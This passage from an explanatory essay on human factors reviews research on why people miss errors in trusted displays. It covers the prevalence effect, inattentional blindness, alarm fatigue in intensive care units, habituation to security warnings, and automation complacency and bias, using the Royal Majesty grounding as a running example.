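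However, misses and false alarms are seldom equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1 again at a base rate of one in a hundred, and a person should report errors as readily as if half of the readings were wrong and both mistakes were equally bad. Requiring stronger evidence as errors get rarer may therefore be reasonable for someone looking for typos but a serious mistake for someone looking for tumours or checking a ship's position.

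People also give up sooner when targets are rare. Most of their searches find nothing, so they learn to answer "absent" quickly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image. Giving up early makes them miss targets they never look at, in addition to those they examine but reject because of a stricter criterion.

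Fleck and Mitroff put much of the effect down to haste. They argued that people often know they have seen a target but answer "absent" before they can stop themselves, and found that people caught such mistakes when they could correct their last answer. But haste can't be the whole cause, because people fail to recognize rare targets even when they look directly at them, as Collins and Schmidt (2026) point out in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*.

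Changing the question people answer can reduce misses. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, each with about 40 adults, in which people had to pick the item most similar to a target in every display, whether or not the display contained one. This greatly reduced the prevalence effect. People doing this task can't answer "absent" out of habit, and they have to compare the items before answering. The result is therefore consistent with misses caused by either a strict criterion or giving up early, but it shows that people can find many of the rare targets they would otherwise miss.

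### Does expectation change perception itself?

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether people weigh expectations against evidence during perception, which would change what they see, or afterwards, which would change only how they interpret it. Both sides can accept the same arithmetic for that weighing. Suppose a gauge's needle is in its normal position 999 times in 1,000, and one glance yields evidence that is 50 times as likely if the needle is out of place than if it is not. The odds that it is out of place are then 50 to 999, or about 1 to 20, so "normal" is still the better guess. A second, independent glance with equally strong evidence would raise the odds that the needle is out of place to about 2.5 to 1.

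On predictive accounts, expectations influence perception itself. Clark (2013) describes the brain as constantly predicting incoming sensory signals. Higher levels of processing send predictions down to lower ones, which send back mainly the difference between the prediction and the signal, called prediction error. The brain gives this error more weight when the signal seems reliable than when it seems noisy. De Lange, Heilbron and Kok (2018) review evidence that expectations alter activity in the brain's sensory areas and bias what people report seeing. Wolfe and colleagues likewise hold that people consciously experience their best guess about the world.

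Pylyshyn (1999) argued that what a person knows or believes can direct attention before the early stages of vision and influence judgment after them, but can't alter those stages themselves. Visual illusions are the standard example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Firestone and Scholl (2016) examined many experiments that seemed to show knowledge or desire changing perception. They argued that the results could instead come from attention, judgment or memory, or from participants working out what the experimenter wanted.

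The illusion is less damaging to predictive accounts than it may seem. Their supporters can say that the visual system has its own expectations, built up over years of seeing, and that a single measurement does not change them. An officer's expectation of a normal screen could be ingrained in this way, or it could be an ordinary belief about the equipment.

The two sides predict different things about a misread gauge. If expectation changes perception, a person who attends to the needle in poor light should see it closer to its usual position than it is. If asked immediately to mark where it was, they should place the mark too close to the usual position, and be further off when the view is worse. A large error on a sharp, well-lit display should be hard to miss, because the prediction error would be large and reliable. If Pylyshyn and Firestone and Scholl are right, a person who attends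 to the needle sees it where it is. People misread the gauge only because they don't attend to the needle, decide that it is close enough to normal, or remember it as normal afterwards. Directing attention to the needle, rewarding accuracy or asking sooner should then reduce misreadings without any change to the display.

The purple playing cards are uncertain evidence for predictive accounts. The students were not simply naming the card they expected, but the glimpses were short, and a student who was unsure whether a card was red or black might have said "purple" as a compromise without seeing purple. Bruner and Postman also cite an experiment by Duncker that did not depend on naming colours. Duncker lit a leaf and a donkey, made of the same green felt, with hidden red light and had people match their colours on an adjustable wheel. They chose a 60-degree sector of green for the leaf and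 39 degrees for the donkey. Word choice is less able to explain this difference, though people may still have set the wheel partly by what they knew about leaves.

The prevalence effect also doesn't show whether expectation changes perception or judgment. The criterion changes and sensitivity does not, which fits a change in judgment, but a change in perception could produce the same result. If expectation made every needle look closer to normal, people would report fewer errors on both wrong and right displays, and the calculation would give a stricter criterion.

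### What people take in without noticing

People most often miss things in plain view when their attention is on something else, a failure called inattentional blindness. *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) reports the best-known experiment, in which 192 people watched a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. Partway through, either a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players for five seconds. Afterwards, 46% of the viewers did not report seeing the woman or the gorilla, even when asked directly.

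When the counting was harder, 55% of people missed the event, compared with 36% when it was easier. Among those who saw the version with the black gorilla, 73% of the people following the white team missed it, compared with 42% of those following the black team. Both groups had equally little reason to expect a gorilla, so expectation can't explain the difference. The gorilla was black, like the players that people following the white team had to ignore.

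Simons and Chabris also mention an experiment by Haines (1989), in which pilots landed in a flight simulator with flight information projected onto the windscreen. Some of them failed to notice another aircraft blocking the runway.

Simons and Chabris argue against the idea that people see the gorilla and forget it at once. They cite an earlier experiment by Becklen and Cervone, who sometimes stopped a similar video while a woman with an umbrella was halfway across the screen. Only 7% of those viewers reported her, compared with about a third of those whose video showed her walking all the way across. If forgetting were the cause, the viewers who were questioned sooner should have reported her more often.

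The people who said "no" may still have taken something in. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker et al., 2025) tested this in five experiments with more than 25,000 participants. In the first, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, near the edge of the display. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people had to say whether a line had been on the left or the right, 64% chose the correct side, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In a later experiment, even people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

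In some experiments, people counted bouncing squares while another object moved across the screen for five seconds. Those who denied noticing the object still did slightly better than chance when asked about its colour and shape, but not when asked which side it had been on. In the largest of these experiments, the reported sensitivity corresponds to about 52% correct for colour and 55% for shape, for someone with no preference for either answer.

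Nartker and colleagues also asked people who had been shown no extra object whether they had noticed one. In the same experiment, 7% of them said yes, while 29% of the people who had been shown an object said no. Under the standard model, about 16% of people shown an object would have said no if they had been equally sensitive but had not leaned towards "no". Nearly half of the apparent blindness would then come from reluctance to say "yes" on weak evidence.

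These group results don't show that everyone took in a little. In the first experiment, 64% would also be the expected score if about a quarter of the people who said "no" knew where the line had been and the rest guessed. Nartker and colleagues favour the view that awareness comes in degrees and that inattention weakens it without removing it. They accept that some of the information may have been unconscious, but they think a correct answer to a direct question is normally a sign of awareness.

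The word "blindness" should therefore mean only that someone failed to notice something. It should not imply that they took in nothing about the object, or that everyone who says "I didn't see it" is in the same state. The officers of the Royal Majesty testified, truthfully as far as anyone knows, that they had not seen the codes SOL and DR. They may have taken in nothing of the codes, or a little that never made them suspicious. This made almost no difference to the ship's safety, because information that raises the accuracy of a forced guess from 50% to 55% will rarely lead anyone to question a display they trust, especially when nobody is asking them to guess.

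## Third explanation: repetition and false alarms teach people to tune a display out

People can learn to ignore a display simply by encountering it many times without consequence. Expectation explains why someone misreads a gauge that is nearly always right, but not why office workers stop reading a clock that is always wrong, or why a nurse might not respond to an alarm that sounds several times an hour.

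Tuning out a display can involve three processes. In habituation, people respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. In learned irrelevance, they pay less attention to a cue because it has predicted nothing in the past. In the vigilance decrement, they get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them.

### Habituation, learned irrelevance and the vigilance decrement

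*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard theory of habituation. A person forms a mental model of a stimulus when they first encounter it and unconsciously compares later stimuli with that model. If they match, the response weakens. The response returns if the stimulus changes, and partly returns after a period without the stimulus because the model fades.

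Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people at the same time each day for five days. Each day, participants saw 260 images for three seconds each. Some were computer security warnings that appeared four times a day without changing, and participants rated how severe each warning was. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell with each repetition. The average number of eye fixations also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. The researchers included 20 new images every day to separate habituation from tiredness, which would have weakened the response to new images too. Attention partly recovered overnight, but by the fifth day the brain scans no longer showed a significant recovery.

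Habituation can also begin quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

Learned irrelevance depends on what a cue has predicted as well as on how often it has appeared. Mackintosh (1973) first exposed rats to a signal and a reinforcer at unrelated times. When the signal later began to predict the reinforcer, these rats learned the connection more slowly than rats that had been exposed to the signal alone, a difference that repetition of the signal can't explain. Le Pelley and McLaren (2003) found a similar effect in people who played an allergist and learned which foods caused which reactions. When the reactions changed, people learned less about foods that had previously predicted nothing, although these foods were now as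 informative as the others.

Research on the vigilance decrement began with British airborne radar observers who searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines in the Second World War. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, the observers missed more and more signals as a watch went on, despite their training and motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

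*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes Mackworth's test. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and participants had to report the skip. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while other accounts say 12 in half an hour. Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour test. A half-hour break restored it completely.

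Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. Some participants were waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. They did worse overall than people without a telephone, but much better just after the call. Others were told to be especially alert when a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone. This made no difference, so the interruption of the phone call may have helped more than the encouragement.

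| Process | What weakens the response | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The same stimulus keeps recurring | A change in the stimulus, or time without it |
| Learned irrelevance | The cue has predicted nothing | Experience that the cue now predicts something, though people learn this slowly |
| Vigilance decrement | A long watch for rare signals | A break or an interruption |

The vigilance decrement is a poor explanation for the Royal Majesty. The officers worked in shifts, so they returned to the GPS screen after a rest, yet they missed the codes SOL and DR for 33.5 hours. Habituation to the codes is also doubtful, because the crew had complained much less about lost satellite signals in the previous four months. The officers had probably seen the codes less often in that time, which should have let their response recover. Learned irrelevance fits somewhat better, because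 an officer who had found the codes meaningless could go on thinking so without seeing them often. But nobody had measured how the officers responded to the codes on earlier voyages.

### Why most warnings of a rare fault are false

Even a detector that seems accurate can teach people to ignore it. Suppose a fault is present on 1 occasion in 1,000. The detector gives a warning on 95% of the occasions with a fault and on 5% of those without one. In 100,000 occasions, the results are:

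| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 warnings are true. The positive predictive value, which is the share of warnings that are true, is therefore about 1.9%, or one in 54. If p is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the formula is:

Positive predictive value = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

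The detector is still informative, since a warning raises the chance of a fault from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 54 and silence lowers it to about 1 in 19,000. But someone who investigates every warning has about a 39% chance of finding nothing wrong in the first 50. This problem gets worse as equipment gets safer. If faults become ten times rarer, only about 0.2% of warnings will indicate a real fault, even though the detector works as well as before.

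Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's alarm threshold, but it will then miss more faults. In the standard model, this detector has a d′ of about 3.3. If it is set to give false alarms on only 0.1% of normal occasions, it will detect only 58% of faults, and even then only 37% of its warnings will be true. Designers usually prefer the false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that they take a fail-safe approach, setting alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible.

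### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

Breznitz (1984) studied how a false alarm affects people's response to the next warning. Volunteers who expected an electric shock and then learned it was cancelled showed weaker signs of fear when a new warning came. Researchers now use the term "cry-wolf effect" more broadly, to describe people responding to alarms more slowly or less often after many false ones.

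Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had people work on a task while alarms of varying reliability went off. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern known as probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

Probability matching is not the best strategy, even for people who only want to be right as often as possible. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Ignoring a display can be a sensible use of attention, but these participants did not ignore alarms in the most sensible way. With a detector whose warnings are true 1.9% of the time, a person who matched exactly would respond to one warning in 54. Unless they could tell which warnings were true, they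 would act on fewer than two of the 95 true ones.

People can avoid tuning out alarms if they have a way to check them. *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2016) cites experiments in which people checked most alarms from an unreliable system against other information instead of ignoring them.

Meyer (2004) distinguished between complying with an alarm and relying on it. People comply when they act on a warning as if there were a real problem, and they rely on the alarm when they do nothing because it is silent. A driver who brakes when a collision warning sounds is complying, and one who looks away from the road because no warning has sounded is relying.

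Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) and several later teams found that false alarms reduce both compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well when it doesn't). Misses mainly reduce reliance. The effect of false alarms on reliance is less expected. One explanation is that false alarms are so noticeable that they damage trust in the whole system. Another is that people quickly stop relying on a system when they doubt it, because overlooking a real problem is usually worse than reacting to a false one.

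Wiczorek and Meyer tested this with 72 students, who saw a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and had to decide whether it contained the target, a 3. An aid gave its own answer, and students could give up two points to see the picture again for three seconds. They gained ten points for a correct decision and lost ten for a wrong one. One aid was right 80% of the time whether it reported a target or no target. Another aid was right in only 60% of its "target" reports, and a third aid was right in only 60% of its "no target" reports. Half the students believed the task represented cancer screening, and the other half believed they were sorting two types of tissue.

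In the cancer version, students with the aid prone to false alarms often checked both "target" and "no target" reports, while students with the aid prone to misses mainly checked "no target" reports. In the tissue version, students with the aid prone to false alarms checked much less. Across all the aids, students checked "no target" reports more often than "target" reports, even when both were equally reliable. Wiczorek and Meyer take this as support for the idea that people are especially afraid of overlooking something. Their evidence that false alarms and misses affect checking differently is weaker, because it comes from comparing averages, and the statistical tests did not show that the type of aid changed which reports students checked. The experiment also provides little evidence about rare faults, because half of the pictures contained a target.

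The officers of the Royal Majesty may have complied too little with the warning codes and relied too much on the silence of the loud position alarm. That alarm would not sound for this fault, so its silence was no evidence that the position was right.

A warning's reliability does not always determine how people respond to it. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reports a driving experiment in which participants ignored the warnings whether or not the warnings were highly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. In one study, false alarms had a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. Warnings may matter less to drivers because they can look at the road for themselves.

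### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have many more alarms than most laboratory experiments. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013, a total of 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which comes to 187 per occupied bed per day, or about eight an hour.

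Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 audible alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% false. One patient accounted for 45% of all the alarms. In most of that patient's recordings, the heart signal was too weak for the monitor to read properly. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too.

The false-alarm rate varied by type of alarm. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, were false, compared with 97% of those for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm. A nurse who treated all alarms alike would therefore be too ready to dismiss some of the most serious ones.

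True alarms often needed no action either. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm, 502 were true, but an implanted device in one patient had dealt with 334 of those episodes. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted the 30 seconds that would call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Nurses therefore have good reason to expect that an alarm will need no action, even though a few need urgent treatment.

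Drew and colleagues also describe a patient's death at another hospital, which was widely publicized in 2010. The monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. US government investigators blamed alarm fatigue, in which staff exposed to many alarms become less sensitive to them.

However, the San Francisco study counted alarms and did not measure how nurses responded to them. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports that nurses responded ineffectively to 61% of alarms before they received the manual and 53% afterwards. An ineffective response could mean that a nurse silenced the alarm without looking for the cause, responded late or ignored it. A late response could mean that the nurse had stopped noticing alarms, or that the nurse was busy with another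 patient.

If repeated exposure causes alarm fatigue, nurses who hear more alarms should suffer more from it. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) reports that a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked less. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the sample was small, the nurses rated their own fatigue, and those who suffered most may have cut their hours. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers have not established how strongly the number of alarms is related to alarm fatigue, or agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue.

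According to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), the organisation that accredits US hospitals received 98 reports of alarm-related harm between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. This total does not show how often staff had tuned the alarm out, because an accident can also be alarm-related if someone had switched the alarm off or set it wrongly.

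### Security warnings over three weeks

Vance and colleagues followed their scanner study with a field experiment that recorded how people responded to each warning. For 15 weekdays, 102 students used their own phones to download and rate three apps a day from a store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a screen listed the app's permissions. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They saw fewer than five of these screens a day on average, and about 37% of them listed a forbidden permission.

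Among students whose screens always looked the same, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55%. The students still cared about the risks. At the end, the average concern rating across all participants was 6.0 out of 7 for the forbidden permissions and 2.0 for the harmless ones.

They may instead have learned that nothing bad happened when they accepted a risky app, since the researchers had made sure all the apps were safe. But this can explain only part of the decline, because another group had the same experience with the apps but saw screens whose appearance kept changing, and their rejection rate fell only to 76%. So about two-thirds of the first group's 32-point decline seems to have come from seeing the same screen design repeatedly, as the habituation theory predicts. The remaining third could reflect what students had learned about the consequences, or boredom with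 the experiment.

Students also rejected risky apps more often after a break of a day or more, which is another sign of habituation. But the overnight recovery was too small to prevent the decline over three weeks.

### Do people stop perceiving the signal or stop acting on it?

The cry-wolf effect can occur without any failure of perception. A nurse who silences an alarm without checking the patient has still heard it. Most of the people in Bliss and colleagues' experiment probably heard the alarms too, and seem to have decided how many were worth responding to.

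The security studies suggest that people also take in less. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, in which people saw the same message repeatedly in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% recognised the change immediately. In a later experiment, the same team found that showing the message more often cut the share who immediately recognised a change to a third. These people had to respond to the message to continue, so they knew it was there, but most did not take in its new contents.

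The brain scans are harder to interpret, because a weaker response to a familiar image could mean either that people see less of it or that they need less effort to see it. The participants in the scanner kept rating the warnings throughout, so they had not stopped seeing them entirely.

Recordings of the brain's electrical activity give more direct evidence of weaker perception. *Attentional Selection and Allocation to Alarm Signals in Complex Environments* (2025) summarises studies in which people's brains responded more weakly to the alarms they missed, both at the early sensory stage and at later stages. But those studies linked the misses to heavy mental workload, so they don't show that repetition has the same effect.

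Vigilance researchers have similarly debated since the 1960s whether people detect fewer signals late in a watch because their sensitivity (d′) has fallen or because their criterion has become stricter. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes two experiments from 1963. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, whereas J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions.

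Thomson and colleagues (2016) objected that many modern vigilance tasks are so easy that people make hardly any false alarms even at the start. If people then demand more evidence before reporting a target, their hits fall but their false alarms have almost no room to fall. In the usual calculation, this can look like a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues added non-targets that resembled the targets, so that people made more false alarms. When the researchers compared only targets with these lookalikes, people's criterion still became stricter, but their sensitivity no longer fell.

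People may also stop attending to the display for a while because they look away, daydream or doze. This reduces both hits and false alarms, so it is easy to confuse with a stricter criterion. McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated the possibilities by varying the strength of the signals. Someone with a stricter criterion should still report very strong signals, but someone who isn't attending will miss those too. They found a stricter criterion, a loss of sensitivity and more lapses of attention. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a larger data set and found evidence of lapses but not of lost sensitivity.

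People may learn to use a stricter criterion. Craig (1978) argued, based on 30 published studies, that people start a watch expecting too many signals and report fewer as they find out how rare signals are. Part of the vigilance decrement would then be a form of probability matching. This account does not easily explain why a break restored performance in Mackworth's test, since people would presumably still remember after half an hour that skips were rare.

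### Displays that never go away

Alarms and security warnings come and go, but a wrong clock stays on the wall. Mackworth's clock was also always in view, but participants had to watch it continuously for skips that were over in a moment. *The vigilance decrement* recounts Broadbent's 1971 conclusion that detection does not decline during a monitoring session when a signal lasts instead of passing quickly. This decline therefore gives little reason to expect people to miss a clock that is wrong all day, or codes that stay on a screen for 33.5 hours.

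Habituation applies more readily, but the experiments used warnings that went away and came back, often in a new place in the sequence or with new contents. People get a break from an office clock only when they leave the room, so their response to it may have less chance to recover. The theory also predicts that people will respond again when something familiar changes, as when they notice a ticking clock only after it stops, but a clock that has been wrong for years offers no such change. On the Royal Majesty, the change was a one-second chirp and two small codes that appeared on a screen in a room behind the bridge. After that, the screen with the codes looked much the same at every reading.

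Learned irrelevance does not require a display to appear and disappear, so it may be the best of the three explanations for the office clock. It also predicts that if someone sets the clock right without telling anyone, people will be slow to discover that it has become useful, because they can find out only by comparing it with another clock, and they stopped doing that years ago.

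## Fourth explanation: people who trust a system stop checking it

After a system has worked well for long enough, people stop checking whether it still works, so they miss the occasion when it doesn't. Trust affects whether someone compares a display with anything else, whereas expectation affects what they see when they glance at it. A ship's officer can copy every digit of a wrong position correctly and never find the error, because there seems to be no reason to check a second receiver.

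### Automation complacency and automation bias

Researchers use two terms for what can happen when people trust automation too much. Automation complacency is when people monitor an automated system less than they should, and so miss its failures. Automation bias is when people use an automated aid's output instead of finding and weighing information themselves.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act on a problem because an automated aid did not point it out, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous combination of drugs because the prescribing software raised no alert. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice, as when a doctor withholds a safe drug because of a mistaken alert.

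Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and argued that the two overlap, because attention plays a central part in each. The overlap is easiest to see in omission errors. Suppose an automatic system corrects most engine faults, and its operator misses one it failed to correct. The operator has monitored the system too little, and has also taken its silence to mean that all was well. Commission errors look different because the person acts on the system's bad advice, but that person may also have neglected to check the gauges.

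### Steady automation and missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants had to steer, manage fuel and catch the gauge malfunctions that an automatic routine missed, three tasks that Bagheri and Jamieson later reused. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either about 88% or a little over half of malfunctions, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the rest.

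A large difference appeared after about 20 minutes. People whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while people whose automation varied in reliability detected 82%. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly every failure, whether or not the reliability varied.

The rarity of failures probably doesn't explain this difference. If the two constant groups were the same size, their automation failed as often, on average, as the alternating automation. But the constant groups' automation performed steadily, while people with alternating automation were reminded every ten minutes that its performance could change.

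It is less clear that the others trusted their automation. Some of them had a routine that failed to detect almost half of the malfunctions, so they had little reason to think it reliable. They may have got used to its failure rate and stopped thinking about it, or put their effort into steering, where they could see the results at once. The experiment shows that steady automation and competing tasks together lead people to miss failures, but not that people missed them because they trusted the automation.

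These failures were also far more frequent than those of most everyday displays. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, therefore had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Each participant did a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or the complex one along with other tasks. With the simple task and with the combined tasks, more people detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who did only the complex task detected it equally well in both periods.

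The trust explanation predicts the decline in the combined tasks, because a failure in the last ten minutes follows at least 20 minutes of perfect service. But the people who had only the complex task saw the same perfect service and did not get worse, so a good record is not enough to make people miss a failure. The decline in the simple task suggests another cause, since no other tasks competed for attention. That decline resembles the vigilance decrement.

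### Missing what an aid misses and doing what it recommends

People can't show automation bias without an automated aid, so a natural test gives the same events to people with and without one. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes such an experiment with 80 students, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Each student completed eight simulated flights lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone.

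Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could make mistakes but that all the other instruments were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six. The averages were:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
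| Wrong advice followed, of 6 cases | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Any response, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event. Students with the aid also followed wrong advice about two-thirds of the time. Almost a quarter of them followed it in all six cases, and only one never did.

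The aid still improved the overall result, adding about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and taking away about six on the twelve events where it failed. The students were right to want it if every event mattered equally, but they would have been better off without it if the mistakes it caused were more than about 1.8 times as bad as the ones it prevented. They would have done best to use the aid and watch the gauges too, but the aid did not seem to free much attention for that, since students with the aid steered no better than the others and found the experiment just as difficult.

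Experts make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested professional pilots in a flight simulator, where a message falsely reported an engine fire. Every pilot who dealt with the message shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments showed normal readings. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude from their review that automation bias affects both novices and experts, whether they work alone or in teams.

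### Whether people need a second task to distract them

Parasuraman and Manzey hold that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Many human-factors researchers thought the same of automation bias. Lyell and Coiera (2017) questioned that view of automation bias in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of 40 studies selected from 890 papers. They included only studies in which people could have done the task by hand and could have checked whether the automation was right.

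They found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically when the task was diagnosis rather than monitoring and the aid's answer was hard to verify. This can be reconciled with the 1993 experiment, in which people with a single task caught nearly every failure. One look at a gauge shows whether its pointer has left the normal range. To check a suggested diagnosis, a doctor may have to examine the patient's records and reason through the case again, which is most of the work the aid was supposed to save.

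A competing task and a difficult check both increase the burden of checking, which is c in the rule p × q × L > c. Lyell and Coiera's finding therefore supports the economy-of-attention explanation as much as the trust explanation. People may accept an answer because they no longer question the system, or because they do question it but decide that checking is too much trouble.

Lyell and Coiera suggest that the mental effort of the task is what matters, but the evidence is mixed. Few of the studies tested whether people with an aid made significantly more errors than people without one, and only six came from health care. Lyell and colleagues then ran their own experiment, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). Participants missed prescribing errors when the software raised no alert, and 52% to 66% of participants, depending on the conditions, acted on a wrong alert.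 The researchers expected harder prescribing tasks and interruptions to affect these errors, but neither did. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so here too the people who relied on the aid had good reason to want it.

### People who doubt a system and still don't check it

Questionnaires that measure trust only weakly predict who misses failures. If trust is a belief that a system is reliable, the link should be stronger, because people who trust a system more should check it less.

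In Skitka's study, the aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it estimated afterwards that it had announced only about 81%. By that estimate, it had failed to announce an event about every three and a half minutes. The students still missed 41% of the events that it did not announce.

Researchers have also tried to measure a general tendency towards complacency. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 20-item scale that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed with 139 students and then tried on 175 more. One item states that people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers. In a 2001 experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, 40 students monitored an automated system while steering and managing fuel by hand. Those who scored high on the scale monitored the system less well, as the trust explanation predicts.

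But they also did worse at steering, which was not automated. Scores on the scale correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, which means the two share about half of their variation. They also correlated at 0.60 with a measure of boredom proneness. The scale may therefore identify people who are inattentive in general, whatever they think of automation.

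People's use of an unreliable system can also be hard to explain by their confidence in it. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which participants could hand over a simple sorting task to automation. Only 35% of students used it under normal conditions and 50% under high workload, but their use did not fall after it failed. In a later experiment, a third of pilots kept using the automation throughout the period when it was failing. Riley did not measure whether people checked the automation, but these pilots at least did not behave as if their reliance depended on a running estimate of its reliability.

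### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

The weak link between ratings and behaviour is less puzzling if trust is not a belief about reliability. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen proposes that to trust something to do its job is "to have an attitude of not questioning" that it will. On this view, trusting a source of information means accepting what it provides without questioning it. Nguyen's examples include trusting a watch to tell the time.

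A person who trusts a watch in this way tends to accept its reading immediately and to dismiss doubts about accepting it. They can still stop trusting it, but only for a stronger reason than would normally count against believing the reading. Nguyen distinguishes this from discounting evidence while considering a question, because the person who trusts does not consider the question at all.

People can therefore have general doubts about something they trust. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how memory fails and admits that her own is fallible, but never questions her recollection of what she had for breakfast. Skitka's students may have been in a similar position. They could say on a questionnaire that the aid was often wrong, yet accept each announcement, and each silence, without question during the flights. Nguyen describes treating a phone calendar the same way, taking an alert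 as an instruction about where to go and the absence of one as a sign that there is nowhere to be.

Trust of this kind can grow without useful new evidence. Nguyen describes a training method for beginning climbers who know that modern ropes hardly ever break but can't stop worrying about them. They jump off the wall again and again until falling bores them. The jumps teach them little about ropes, but the worry goes away. Trust can also be lost this way. After another driver hit Nguyen's car head-on, Nguyen had the same opinion of the average driver but could no longer drive without suspicion.

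These examples suggest how to distinguish trust from economy of attention. If people are economising on attention, they should check more only when they come to think that errors have become more likely or more harmful, or that checking has become easier or more effective. If Nguyen is right, a frightening failure could make them check more, and long uneventful use could make them check less, without changing any of those estimates. Nobody has shown this for ordinary displays, and the estimates people report may not be the ones that guide their behaviour.

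The two explanations share a starting point. Nguyen holds that people with limited minds have to settle some questions and stop reconsidering them, as they do after deciding where to have dinner. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) describes how Nguyen buys whatever is on a shopping list shared with a spouse, often without remembering who added which item. The essay calls such openings into the mind "enormously efficient – and dangerous". Trusting the list saves effort because people don't consider, item by item, whether it needs checking, but for the same reason they don't notice when it starts to need checking.

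### Whether anyone can trust an object

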